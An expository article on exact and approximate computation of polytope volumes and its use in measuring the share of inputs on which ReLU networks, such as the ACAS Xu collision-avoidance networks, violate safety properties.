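# Computing the volume of polytopes and of the violating regions of ReLU networks

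## Polytopes, volume and the linear regions of a ReLU network

A polytope is a bounded region with flat sides, such as a polygon in the plane, a cube or pyramid in three dimensions, or their counterparts in higher dimensions. Its volume is length in one dimension, area in two and ordinary volume in three. In higher dimensions, volume follows the same rules: the volume of a box is the product of its side lengths, and the volumes of pieces that do not overlap add up. Computing volume is an old problem in geometry and computer science, and it is now also useful in the study of neural networks. The ReLU network, one of the most common kinds, divides its possible inputs into polytopes and follows a linear formula on each. If a safety requirement is also linear, the inputs on which the network violates it form polytopes too, and their total volume measures how much of the input space violates the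 requirement.

### Two descriptions of a polytope

A linear inequality such as x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 3 keeps the points on one side of a flat boundary and discards the rest. The boundary is a line in the plane and a hyperplane in general; the side that remains is a half-space. The inequality description of a polytope lists finitely many half-spaces whose intersection is the polytope. The vertex description lists its corners instead, and the polytope is then their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them all. (A set is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its points.)

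Inequalities and vertices describe the same polytopes, but they make different facts easy to see. *Algebraic and geometric methods in enumerative combinatorics* (2014) gives two examples. The intersection of two polytopes is obviously a polytope if both are described by inequalities, since one only has to merge the lists, and the projection of a polytope is obviously a polytope if it is described by its vertices. Neither fact is clear from the other description, and translating between the two takes considerable work.

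One difficulty is that a polytope can have far more vertices than inequalities. The unit cube in n dimensions is defined by two inequalities per coordinate, 0 ≤ xᵢ and xᵢ ≤ 1, so it has 2n facets (flat sides). Each vertex sets every coordinate to 0 or 1, so there are 2ⁿ vertices. The cube has 6 facets and 8 vertices in three dimensions, and 40 facets and 1,048,576 vertices in 20 dimensions. In 100 dimensions, it has 200 facets and about 10³⁰ vertices, more than any computer could list. A polytope can also have far more facets than vertices. *Comparative computational results for some vertex and facet enumeration codes* (2015) cites one in dimension 20 with 40 vertices and 40,060,020 facets. For m inequalities in dimension d, the number of vertices can grow like m to the power ⌊d/2⌋ (d/2, rounded down), according to *Some Algorithmic Problems in Polytope Theory*. This is tolerable for a small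 fixed d but impractical as d grows. Neural networks produce inequalities, so a volume method that begins by listing vertices can fail before it computes any volume.

### How a ReLU network divides its inputs

A ReLU unit outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. A ReLU network stacks layers of these units, with each layer taking the previous layer's outputs as its inputs, and ends with plain weighted sums. A unit is on when its z is positive and off otherwise. An input's activation pattern is the list of on and off states it produces across the network.

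The inputs that produce a given pattern are those that satisfy one linear inequality per unit. In the first layer, every z is a linear function of the input (strictly, affine, meaning linear plus a constant), so requiring a unit to be on or off imposes one linear inequality. A unit that is on outputs its z and a unit that is off outputs zero, so under the fixed pattern the first layer's outputs are also linear in the input. The same reasoning applies to each later layer, so every unit adds one inequality and the network's output is a single linear formula. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Xu, Vaughan and colleagues, 2021) computes the inequalities and the formula by replacing the weights of every "off" unit with zeros and multiplying the matrices together. The inputs in a bounded box that satisfy all these inequalities form a linear region, which is a polytope on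 which the network is linear.

Most conceivable patterns never occur, because their inequalities contradict one another. One network that Xu and colleagues trained, with two inputs and a single hidden layer of 20 units, has over a million conceivable patterns but only 91 regions in the square where the inputs lie. Another has hidden layers of 10 and 5 units. Its first layer divides the square into 20 pieces, which the second refines into 41. Exact methods must find the patterns that occur, either by stepping from a region to its neighbours or by passing the input box through the network layer by layer.

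In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) found six conflicting definitions of "linear region" in use. Some merge neighbouring pieces that share a formula, and some count pieces with no volume. One of their small networks has 7, 5, 4 or 3 regions depending on the definition. The choice doesn't affect the total volume, because merging pieces doesn't change it and pieces with no volume add nothing to it.

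A safety property specifies a box of inputs and a linear condition on the outputs. The violating region is the set of inputs in the box whose outputs break the condition. It is a preimage, the set of inputs that a network maps into a given output set. Inside one linear region the output is linear in the input, so "the output is at least 1/2" is one more linear inequality on the input. Adding it to the inequalities that define the region gives a polytope, possibly an empty one. If a violation requires several inequalities to hold at once, one adds them all. If any one of several is enough, the region contributes a polytope for each, and these may overlap unless they are split into disjoint pieces.

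Polytopes from different linear regions overlap at most on their boundaries. In the first layer where two activation patterns differ, some unit is on in one and off in the other. The patterns match in all earlier layers, so the unit's input is the same linear function z under both. One region lies where z > 0 and the other where z ≤ 0. Even with their boundaries included, the regions can meet only where z = 0, which is at most a hyperplane and has no volume. The volumes of the pieces therefore add up to the volume of the violating region. However, a program that writes the conditions as z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 can count a polytope twice. This happens when a unit's input is exactly zero throughout a region, because both conditions then hold there.

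### A worked example

Take the unit square as the input box and let

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

with a violation wherever f(x) is at least 1/2. This is a network with one hidden layer of two units. The first unit switches on the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 and the second on the line x₁ = x₂. These are the diagonals of the square, so there are four linear regions, each a triangle of area 1/4 with a corner at the centre.

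| Region | First unit | Second unit | f(x) | Violating part | Its area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right triangle | on | on | 2x₁ − 1 | x₁ ≥ 3/4 | 3/16 |
| Top triangle | on | off | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 3/2 | 1/16 |
| Bottom triangle | off | on | x₁ − x₂ | x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1/2 | 1/16 |
| Left triangle | off | off | 0 | none | 0 |

In the right triangle, the condition x₁ ≥ 3/4 leaves a trapezoid. Its vertical parallel sides have length 1/2 at x₁ = 3/4 and length 1 at x₁ = 1. They are 1/4 apart, so the area is 1/4 × (1/2 + 1)/2 = 3/16. In the top triangle, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 3/2 leaves a triangle with corners (1/2, 1), (1, 1) and (3/4, 3/4). Its base is 1/2 and its height is 1/4, so its area is 1/16. The violating region in the bottom triangle is the mirror image, with corners (1/2, 0), (1, 0) and (3/4, 1/4), so its area is also 1/16. In total, the violating regions cover 5/16 of the square, or 31.25%.

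The three pieces form a single C-shaped region, open to the left. It is not convex, because the points (1/2, 0) and (1/2, 1) both violate but f is zero at their midpoint, (1/2, 1/2). So even two units can make the violating region non-convex, and much of the theory of volume depends on convexity.

### Why the share is worth knowing

An ordinary verifier determines whether any input in the box violates the property. In the example, the answer is yes, and it stays yes when the threshold rises from 1/2 to 0.99, although the violating area drops from 0.3125 to about 0.005. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same criticism for controllers trained by trial and error, because a result of "violated" doesn't show whether the controller breaks the property almost always or only in extremely rare cases.

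Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, argue for counting violations on practical grounds. A count can rank two networks that both fail a yes-or-no check, and training could try to reduce it. They round inputs to a fixed number of decimals and define the violation rate as the fraction of inputs in the box that violate the property. In the worked example, a grid with spacing 0.01 has 10,201 points, of which 3,276, or 32.1%, violate the property. This is slightly above the true 31.25% because points on the edges count in full. The difference shrinks as the grid gets finer, so for continuous inputs the violation rate is the fraction of the box's volume that violates the property. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PREMAP*, build this kind of ratio into the property itself by asking whether the inputs with acceptable outputs fill at least a proportion p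 of the box. With p = 1, this is the ordinary yes-or-no question except that it ignores violations of zero volume.

Marzari and colleagues also interpret the rate as a probability of error. This interpretation holds only if every input in the box is equally likely, which is seldom true of the inputs a deployed system receives.

### ACAS Xu, the standard test

Most methods for measuring violating volume have been tested on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that tells an aircraft whether and how to turn. Its designers encoded the decisions in a large lookup table. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an early verifier for ReLU networks, explains that neural networks were brought in to save memory. The table took over 2 GB, a concern on certified aircraft hardware, and 45 small networks could replace it in under 3 MB.

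There is one network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle towards it, its relative heading, and the two aircraft's speeds. It outputs scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and its advice is the option with the lowest score. The 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ conceivable activation patterns, around 10⁹⁰, but the input box has only five dimensions, which makes exact measurement thinkable. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) reports 186 network-and-property pairs from the benchmark's ten properties, with a limit of 116 seconds for each tool to answer yes or no on each pair.

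A yes-or-no verdict doesn't show what share of inputs violates a property, as property φ₂ illustrates. It concerns an intruder that is distant and much slower than one's own aircraft, and requires that "clear of conflict" never get the highest score, which would make it the worst choice. *Reluplex* tested 36 networks and found violations in 35 (Marzari and colleagues report 34). Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, list exact violation rates of 0.15%, 1.43% and 2.20% for three of the failing networks. The highest of these rates is almost fifteen times the lowest, although all three networks get the same verdict.

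A violation here is not necessarily dangerous. *Reluplex* reports that the failures of φ₂ were later judged acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory. The networks are also not the operational system. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the 45 networks with the certified tables. The networks matched the tables on 92% to 99% of states where the table advises no manoeuvre, but on only 57% to 70% of states where it calls for one.

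Numbers from different papers may also measure different things. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, also use ACAS Xu, but with Gaussian-distributed inputs. They also reverse φ₂, counting an input as unsafe when "clear of conflict" gets the lowest score. The safe probability they report for one network, between 0.923 and 0.972, therefore cannot be compared with the violation rates above, which assume uniformly distributed inputs.

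### Hardness and kinds of error

Computer scientists call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. Consider a logical formula with 50 true-or-false variables. Checking whether one assignment makes it true is quick, but there are 2⁵⁰ assignments, about 10¹⁵. Deciding whether any assignment works is a typical problem in the class NP, and counting how many work is a typical problem in the class #P. A problem is #P-hard if an efficient method for it would give an efficient method for every counting problem in which each candidate solution can be checked quickly. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, since a count above zero shows that a solution exists and a count of zero shows that none does. Researchers widely believe that neither problem can be solved efficiently.

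Marzari and colleagues proved that counting violating inputs is #P-hard by turning formulas into networks whose violating inputs match the satisfying assignments one to one. A proof from the 1980s showed that computing the exact volume of even a single polytope is also #P-hard. These results are about the worst case as problems grow, so they do not rule out exact answers for particular networks. Each of the three ACAS Xu rates above took between 4.5 and 12.5 hours to compute.

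When an exact answer takes too much computation, one settles for an estimate, and it matters whether its error is stated as relative or additive. An (ε, δ)-approximation lies within a factor 1 ± ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. For the worked example, where the true value is 5/16, a randomized method with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 must return a value between 0.281 and 0.344 in at least 95% of its runs. Additive error is the difference between the estimate and the true value, so an estimate of 5/16 with additive error at most 0.01 lies between 0.3025 and 0.3225.

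Additive and relative error are much alike for a share near one third, but they differ greatly for a small share. With an additive error of one percentage point, an estimate for the ACAS Xu network that fails on 0.15% of the box could be anything from 0 to 1.15%, and it could come out above the estimate for the network that fails on 1.43%. The guaranteed intervals that Boetius and colleagues computed in an hour also show this difference. The interval for the 0.15% network, from 0.08% to 0.29%, is only 0.21 points wide, but its upper end is 3.6 times its lower end. The interval for the 2.20% network, from 1.97% to 2.57%, is nearly three times as wide, but its upper end is only 1.3 times its lower end.

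The gap between additive and relative error becomes extreme in high dimension. The corner of the n-dimensional unit cube where the coordinates sum to at most 1 has volume 1/n!, which is less than 3 × 10⁻⁷ for n = 10. A program that always outputs 0 is within an additive error of 0.01 of this volume, but it fails every (ε, δ)-approximation with ε and δ below 1.

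## Exact volume algorithms, from 1979

An algorithm that calculates with fractions instead of rounded decimals can return a volume with no error at all. The usual exact algorithms reduce the polytope to simplices, because a simplex has an easy volume formula. A simplex is a triangle in the plane, a tetrahedron in three dimensions and, in n dimensions, the convex hull of n + 1 points that do not all lie in one hyperplane. If its corners are v₀, v₁, …, vₙ, its volume is

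|det(v₁ − v₀, …, vₙ − v₀)| / n!

The determinant gives the volume of the slanted box whose edges run from v₀ to the other corners, and the simplex fills 1/n! of that box. The factorial comes from the formula for the volume of a pyramid, which in n dimensions is base × height / n. A simplex is a pyramid whose base is a simplex one dimension lower, so the base contributes a factor of 1/(n − 1), and so on down.

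Triangulation methods cut the polytope into non-overlapping simplices and add up their volumes. Signed decomposition methods use pieces that may extend outside the polytope, and subtract the volumes of some pieces to correct for the excess.

### Cutting the polytope into simplices

A pentagon from Lawrence's *Polytope Volume Computation* (1989) can illustrate both families. Its inequalities are x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0, x₂ ≤ 4, −x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 and 3x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 15, and its corners are (0, 0), (5, 0), (7/3, 4), (2, 4) and (0, 2). Lines from the origin to (7/3, 4) and (2, 4) cut it into three triangles. The determinant formula gives areas of 10, 2/3 and 2, so the pentagon has area 38/3.

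In 1979 Cohen and Hickey's *Two Algorithms for Determining Volumes of Convex Polyhedra* gave an exact method for computing the volume of a polytope in any dimension. The method picks a vertex and joins it to every facet that does not contain it. The resulting pyramids fill the polytope without overlapping. Each pyramid's base is a polytope one dimension lower, which the method splits in the same way until only simplices remain. The method needs both the vertices and the inequalities, because it uses a list of which vertices lie on which facets.

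Two other triangulation methods start from the vertices alone. A boundary triangulation cuts every facet into simplices and joins each of these to one point inside the polytope. A Delaunay triangulation adds a dimension, lifts each vertex x to the height |x|² in it, and computes the convex hull of the lifted points. It then projects the lower facets of that hull back down, which gives simplices that fill the polytope.

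### Adding and subtracting simplices

The unit square lies inside the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), which has area 2. The rest of the triangle consists of two smaller triangles, one to the right of the square and one above it, each with area 1/2. The area of the square is therefore 2 − 1/2 − 1/2 = 1.

Lawrence turned this idea into a general procedure, published in a journal in 1991. He chose a linear function f(x) = c·x that changes along every edge of the polytope. At each vertex he took the inequalities that hold with equality there and reversed some of them, so that the solutions form a cone on which f is smallest at the vertex. He gave the cone a sign of +1 if he had reversed an even number of inequalities and −1 if odd. Using Gram's relation, a classical identity about the cones at the faces of a polytope, he proved that the signs of the cones containing a point add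 up to 1 if the point is in the polytope and 0 otherwise.

The cones are infinite, but cutting them all off where f reaches some value t, larger than any value of f on the polytope, turns them into simplices. For the square with f(x) = x₁ + x₂, the signed total is

t²/2 − (t − 1)²/2 − (t − 1)²/2 + (t − 2)²/2.

At t = 2 these are the triangles above. At t = 3 the sum is 4.5 − 2 − 2 + 0.5, which is again 1. In general the total is a polynomial in t that equals the volume for every large t, so it must be constant, and one may put t = 0 even though the cut-off cones no longer have any geometric meaning there. The result is Lawrence's formula:

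vol(P) = Σ f(v)ⁿ / (n! · δᵥ · γ₁γ₂⋯γₙ), summed over the vertices v of P.

Here P is the polytope of all x with aᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ for every i. It must be simple, meaning that exactly n of these inequalities hold with equality at each vertex. For a vertex v, δᵥ is the absolute value of the determinant of the matrix whose columns are the vectors aᵢ of those n inequalities. The coefficients γ₁, …, γₙ express c as a combination of the same n vectors, so they differ from vertex to vertex. For the pentagon with f(x) = x₁ + x₂, the terms are as follows.

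| Vertex | f(v) | δᵥ | γ₁, γ₂ | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | −1, −1 | 0 |
| (5, 0) | 5 | 3 | 1/3, −1/3 | −75/2 |
| (7/3, 4) | 19/3 | 3 | 1/3, 1/3 | 361/6 |
| (2, 4) | 6 | 1 | −1, 2 | −9 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 1 | 1, −2 | −1 |

The terms add up to 38/3, as they should. If the boundaries of more than n inequalities meet at a vertex, shifting them slightly splits it into several vertices where the formula applies.

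The answer does not depend on f because the signed cones cover the polytope exactly once for any f. For example, for the unit square with f(x) = c₁x₁ + c₂x₂, the terms are 0 at the origin, −c₁/(2c₂) at (1, 0), −c₂/(2c₁) at (0, 1) and (c₁ + c₂)²/(2c₁c₂) at (1, 1). Their sum is 1 for all non-zero c₁ and c₂.

The individual terms do depend on f, which can cause large rounding errors on a computer. If f hardly changes along some edge, one of the γ's is close to zero and the term is huge. With c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0.001, the square's area comes out as 501.0005 − 500 − 0.0005. With c₂ = 10⁻¹⁶, the two large terms are about 5 × 10¹⁵, where neighbouring numbers in standard floating-point format are 1 apart, so the rounding error can be as large as the area itself. Lawrence himself warned of this loss of precision. *Computing the Volume of Polytropes* (2025) works through a four-dimensional case in which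 one term is about −2.9 million and another about +2.7 million.

A recursive method that Jean Lasserre published in 1983 avoids the vertices altogether. It rests on the formula

vol(P) = (1/n) · Σ hᵢ · volₙ₋₁(Fᵢ),

where Fᵢ is the i-th facet, volₙ₋₁ is its volume in its own dimension, and hᵢ is the distance from the origin to the hyperplane that contains it. The distance counts as negative if the origin violates the i-th inequality. To find the volume of a facet, one uses the facet's equation to eliminate a variable, which leaves a polytope in n − 1 variables, and applies the formula again. For the pentagon, the two sides through the origin contribute nothing and the other three contribute 10, 2/3 and 2, which are the triangles of the triangulation. Lawrence noted that the method often amounts to a triangulation in this way. It subtracts when the origin lies outside. For the square with 1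 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, the formula gives (2 − 1 + 1 + 0)/2 = 1.

### Which method suits which polytope

Büeler, Enge and Fukuda (2000), in *Exact Volume Computation for Polytopes*, implemented every algorithm they could find and timed them on 20 polytopes with 8 to 15 dimensions. These included cubes, their duals the cross-polytopes, polytopes defined by random inequalities, convex hulls of random points, and polytopes from combinatorial optimization. Enge (2020), in *[Re] Volume computation for polytopes* reran the code on a laptop. A selection of his times, in seconds, follows. "Failed" means that the answer was wrong or the computation was out of reach.

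| Polytope | Dimension | Facets | Vertices | Cohen–Hickey | Hybrid | Lawrence | Lasserre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 14 | 28 | 16,384 | failed | 35 | 0.15 | 0.093 |
| Random inequalities | 10 | 25 | 7,724 | 590 | 6.7 | 0.15 | 5.7 |
| Cut polytope | 15 | 368 | 32 | 0.67 | 0.32 | failed | failed |
| Cross-polytope | 9 | 512 | 18 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | failed | 16 |

Signed decomposition works better on simple polytopes, which tend to have few facets and many vertices, while triangulation works better on simplicial polytopes, whose facets are all simplices and which tend to have many facets and few vertices. In each case, the better method produces fewer pieces. Cohen and Hickey's method cuts the n-dimensional cube into n! simplices, about 87 billion for n = 14, while Lawrence's formula has one term per vertex, or 16,384. Triangulation divides the nine-dimensional cross-polytope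 into only 256 simplices, formed by joining one vertex to the 256 facets that do not contain it, which are already simplices. Lawrence's formula requires nine facets at each vertex, but this polytope has 256 at each, and splitting each vertex into simple ones produces a great many terms.

Fukuda's FAQ entry *Is there any efficient algorithm to compute the volume* (2004) states the rule the other way round. This is probably a slip, since the timings contradict it.

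The three authors' own hybrid method was the only one to finish all 20 polytopes. Like Cohen and Hickey's, it works down through the facets, but it stores the volumes of lower-dimensional faces that several facets share, so it computes each only once. It also computes a pyramid's volume directly from its height and base where that saves work.

### Software and the dimensions it reaches

The comparison produced VINCI, a free program that contains most of these methods. VINCI calculates in floating point and relies on other programs to convert between inequalities and vertices. These include lrs, which lists vertices in exact arithmetic, and Qhull, which computes convex hulls and Delaunay triangulations in floating point. LattE, which began as a program for counting the integer points in polytopes, and Normaliz both compute volumes and integrals exactly. Normaliz implements both triangulation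 and Lawrence's method.

Enge found that his 2020 laptop ran the code 37 to 450 times faster than the 1997 workstation had. The ranking of the methods was unchanged, and he concluded that one still couldn't compute volumes in much higher dimensions, because the running time grows exponentially. *Polytope volume by descent in the face lattice* (2018), which describes a Normaliz algorithm, however, disputes a claim that exact packages cannot handle general polytopes above dimension 15.

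The difficulty of computing a volume exactly depends on the number of pieces as much as on the dimension. Normaliz has computed volumes in dimension 119 for polytopes from voting theory, where the volumes give the probabilities of paradoxes in elections with five candidates. These polytopes have few facets, which suits Lawrence's method, but the terms it adds can reach 10¹⁰⁰ while the total is around 10⁻⁶. Normaliz handles this by calculating each term as an exact fraction and, in the largest cases, keeping 100 decimal places when it adds them. VINCI's floating-point version of Lawrence's method fails even with four candidates, where it returned about 9 × 10⁻⁸ for a volume of about 1.3 × 10⁻²⁵.

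Progress on cut polytopes has been slower. The cut polytope on k points describes the ways of dividing them into two groups, with one coordinate for each pair of points. The 1997 experiments included the one on six points, in dimension 15. *On the volumes of the elliptope, metric polytope, and cut polytope* (Avis, Devroye and Deza, 2026) reports exact volumes up to seven points, in dimension 21, computed with lrs and Normaliz. It does the same for the metric polytope, which is larger and has the same coordinates but far fewer inequalities. For eight or more points, where the dimension is at least 28, it gives only randomized estimates of the metric polytope's volume.

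A formula made for one family of polytopes can reach much higher dimensions than general software. In *A lattice path model for the volume of the Monge polytope*, Erickson and Jones (2026) give such a formula for a polytope of square or rectangular matrices that arises in transport planning. General triangulation software on their laptops could handle only up to 6 × 6 matrices (dimension 35). Their formula, a sum over paths through a grid, took a fraction of a second for 20 × 20 matrices (dimension 399). Special structure doesn't always help this much. They cite the Birkhoff polytope of 10 × 10 matrices (dimension 81), whose volume took the equivalent of almost 17 years to compute on a 1 GHz processor.

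### Why a fixed dimension keeps the cost polynomial

Every vertex is the solution of n of the polytope's m inequalities taken as equations. An algorithm can therefore find all the vertices by solving every choice of n inequalities as equations and checking each solution against the other inequalities. There are at most mⁿ choices. If n is fixed at 5, for example, this bound is m⁵, which is polynomial in m but grows quickly.

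For fixed n, the rest of the work stays polynomial for similar reasons. Each face of the polytope is determined by at most n of the inequalities, so there are polynomially many faces, and a triangulation that works down through them has polynomially many simplices. Lawrence's formula has one term per vertex. Lasserre's recursion branches into at most m facets at each of n levels, which gives at most mⁿ cases. The fractions also stay manageable, although Lawrence showed that they can become very long as n grows. *Faster Approximate Fixed Points of $\ell_\infty$-Contractions* (2026) gives the running time of exact methods as Nᴼ⁽ⁿ⁾, where N is the length of the input.

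One can also fix the number of inequalities and let the dimension n grow. *A Laplace transform algorithm for the volume of a convex polytope* (2001) treats polytopes of points with non-negative coordinates that satisfy m further inequalities. Its running time grows roughly like nᵐ, compared with mⁿ for other methods. *On the complexity of two-stage stochastic linear optimization with small second stage* (2026) has a related result for a unit box cut by a fixed number m of inequalities with integer coefficients. If x is a random point of the box, the left-hand sides of the inequalities form a random point in only m dimensions. The proof builds up the density of that point one coordinate of x at a time, then integrates it over the values the inequalities allow. The running time is polynomial in the dimension and in the size of the coefficients, but not in their number of digits. With long coefficients,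 the problem is #P-hard even for a single inequality.

The linear regions of a ReLU network usually have many inequalities, but some networks have few inputs. A region of an ACAS Xu network has five dimensions and 310 inequalities, including the 10 of the input box. It has at most 93,942 vertices, by the known upper bound. With the same number of inequalities in 20 dimensions, the bound is about 1.4 × 10¹⁸.

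## Why exact volume is hard and what deterministic approximation can reach, from 1986

Two groups of results from the 1980s help explain why exact methods become so slow as the dimension grows. The first shows that computing exact volume is #P-hard for explicit polytopes, whose inequalities or vertices are given to the algorithm, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely but not ruled out. The second concerns deterministic algorithms, which make no random choices, when they must use a membership oracle. The oracle reports whether a given point lies in the body, and the algorithm has little other information about it. Such an algorithm cannot even approximate the volume well efficiently, and the proof needs no unproved assumption. Neither group settles whether a deterministic algorithm can efficiently approximate the volume of an explicit polytope.

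### The unit cube cut by one inequality

Dyer and Frieze (1988), in *On the Complexity of Computing the Volume of a Polyhedron*, proved that computing a polytope's volume is as hard as computing the permanent of a matrix, whether the input lists facets or vertices. The permanent has the same terms as the determinant but no minus signs, and computing it is #P-hard. Leonid Khachiyan also published a hardness proof in 1989. Gunluk (2026), in *Deterministic Volume Estimation of Truncated Hypercubes*, recalls that computing the volume is #P-hard even for the unit cube cut by a single inequality a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b, where the aᵢ are positive integers.

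The volume V(b) of this polytope has an explicit formula. Without the upper limits xᵢ ≤ 1, the inequality leaves a simplex with one corner at the origin and the others at distance b/aᵢ along each axis. Its volume is bⁿ/(n!·a₁⋯aₙ). From this one must subtract the points where some coordinate exceeds 1. For a set S of coordinates, write a(S) for the sum of the aᵢ with i in S. The points where every coordinate in S exceeds 1 form a smaller simplex of the same shape, because putting xᵢ = 1 + yᵢ for these coordinates lowers the limit from b to b − a(S). Subtracting the simplices for single coordinates removes the points with two large coordinates twice, so one adds back the simplices for pairs, subtracts those for triples, and so on. The result is

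V(b) = Σ (−1)^|S| · max(0, b − a(S))ⁿ / (n! · a₁a₂⋯aₙ), summed over all subsets S of {1, …, n}.

For a = (1, 2) and b = 2, the four subsets contribute 4, −1, 0 and 0, so the area is 3/(2 · 2) = 3/4. This matches the geometry, since the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 2 cuts the triangle with corners (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 1/2) off the unit square, and removing its area of 1/4 leaves 3/4.

The formula has 2ⁿ terms, about 10¹⁵ for n = 50. Given the hardness theorem, any regrouping of the terms is unlikely to give an efficient method.

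### From volumes to subset counts

If the aᵢ are the weights of n objects and b is the capacity of a knapsack, the subsets with a(S) ≤ b are the selections that fit. Counting them is #P-hard, and one can recover the count from exact volumes.

The weights are integers, so no subset has a weight strictly between b and b + 1. As t moves from b to b + 1, the same subsets contribute to the formula throughout, and n!·a₁⋯aₙ·V(t) is a single polynomial of degree n in t. Its coefficient of tⁿ is the number of fitting subsets of even size minus the number of odd size. Call this difference D(b). A polynomial of degree n follows from its values at n + 1 points, and for equally spaced points the leading coefficient works out as

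D(b) = nⁿ · a₁⋯aₙ · Σ (−1)ⁿ⁻ʲ · C(n, j) · V(b + j/n), summed over j = 0, …, n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j objects out of n. In the example, V is 3/4 at b = 2, 15/16 at 2.5 and 1 at 3. So D(2) = 4 · 2 · (3/4 − 15/8 + 1) = −1. This is right, since the empty set and the two single objects fit but the pair does not.

The alternating signs still prevent D from giving the total, because subsets of even and odd size cancel. We can separate the sizes by adding the same number M to every weight, with M larger than the sum of all the original weights. A subset S of size k then weighs kM + a(S), which is more than any subset with fewer objects. With capacity kM + b, all subsets of fewer than k objects fit, no subsets of more than k objects fit, and those of size k fit exactly when a(S) ≤ b. The smaller subsets contribute a known sum of binomial coefficients to D, and subtracting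 it leaves the number of fitting subsets of size k, up to sign.

In the example, M = 4 gives weights 5 and 6. With capacity 6, D is −1. The empty set contributes 1, so the single objects contribute −2, which means each object fits on its own. With capacity 10, D is again −1. The empty set and the single objects contribute 1 − 2 = −1, so the pair contributes 0 and does not fit. The total number of sets that fit is 1 + 2 + 0 = 3. In general the procedure needs n(n + 1) volumes, so an efficient algorithm for exact volume would give an efficient algorithm for counting the sets that fit.

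The volumes must be exact or nearly exact. For n = 20, the formula for D multiplies them by 20²⁰, about 10²⁶, and by the product of the weights, so a tiny relative error in one volume can produce an error larger than the count. The proof therefore does not rule out approximating the volume.

It also relies on weights with many digits, since exact volume is easy for a single inequality with small integer coefficients.

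### Order polytopes

Another reduction avoids long numbers. Suppose some of n tasks must come before others. *Two Poset Polytopes* (Stanley, 1986) relates the combinatorics of such orderings to the order polytope, the set of points in the unit cube with xᵢ ≤ xⱼ whenever task i must precede task j. Sorting a point's coordinates puts the tasks in an order. The n! possible orders divide the cube into n! simplices of equal volume, and the order polytope consists of the simplices whose orders obey the constraints. Its volume is therefore the number of valid orders divided by n!. With three tasks, if tasks 1 and 2 must both precede task 3, two of the six orders are valid and the volume is 1/3.

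Graham Brightwell and Peter Winkler proved in 1991 that counting the valid orders, known as linear extensions, is #P-hard. So exact volume is hard even when all coefficients are 0, 1 or −1. Lovász and Simonovits (1993), in *Random Walks in a Convex Body and an Improved Volume Algorithm*, call this a strong improvement on the earlier hardness results.

Computing the volume can also be hard when a polytope has few vertices. Gritzmann and Klee, in *Computational Convexity*, list the problem as #P-hard for the convex hull of a cross-polytope and one additional integer point, which has at most 2n + 1 vertices. They also list some families that remain tractable as the dimension grows, including polytopes described by their vertices where the number of edges at each vertex exceeds the minimum, n, by at most a fixed constant.

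### Answers too long to write down

The volume of an order polytope is a short fraction whose denominator divides n!. But Lawrence proved that some polytopes with short descriptions have volumes that need exponentially many digits, so printing the exact answer takes exponential time.

An example is the polytope defined by xᵢ ≥ 0 and xᵢ + c·x ≤ 1 for every i, where c = (1, 2, 4, …, 2ⁿ⁻¹). It is a distorted cube with one vertex for each subset S of the coordinates. Lawrence's formula also allows a constant in the linear function f, and with f(x) = 1 − c·x the volume becomes

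Σ (−1)^|S| / (1 + c(S)), divided by n! · 2ⁿ⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾ᐟ².

Here c(S) is a sum of distinct powers of two, so 1 + c(S) takes each value from 1 to 2ⁿ exactly once. For n = 2 the volume is (1 − 1/2 − 1/3 + 1/4)/4 = 5/48. A prime between 2ⁿ⁻¹ and 2ⁿ divides only one of these values, itself, so no other term can cancel it, and it must divide the denominator of the volume in lowest terms. In 20 dimensions the polytope has 40 inequalities with coefficients of at most 20 binary digits, but the product of these primes has over 220,000 decimal digits. Each further dimension roughly doubles that length.

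Gritzmann and Klee conclude from Lawrence's result that no polynomial-memory algorithm can compute the exact volume of a polytope from its inequalities. Rounding the answer removes this obstacle, which is separate from #P-hardness, since computing the volume of an order polytope is #P-hard even though the volume can be written as a short fraction.

### Algorithms that see only a membership oracle

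Suppose a deterministic algorithm asks whether each of m points lies in a convex body, and it receives the correct answers for the unit ball. The convex hull of the "yes" points would give the same answers, because it contains those points and lies inside the ball. The algorithm therefore returns the same volume estimate for both bodies.

Elekes (1986) showed in *A geometric inequality and the complexity of computing volume* that the unit ball and the convex hull of the "yes" points have very different volumes. Each "yes" point v defines a ball whose diameter runs from the centre of the unit ball to v. This ball has radius at most 1/2, so its volume is at most 1/2ⁿ times that of the unit ball.

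The m small balls together cover the hull. A point x lies outside the small ball of v exactly when x·v < x·x. If x were outside every small ball, this inequality would also hold with any weighted average of the v's in place of v. But every point x of the hull is such an average, which would give x·x < x·x, a contradiction. The hull therefore fills at most m/2ⁿ of the unit ball.

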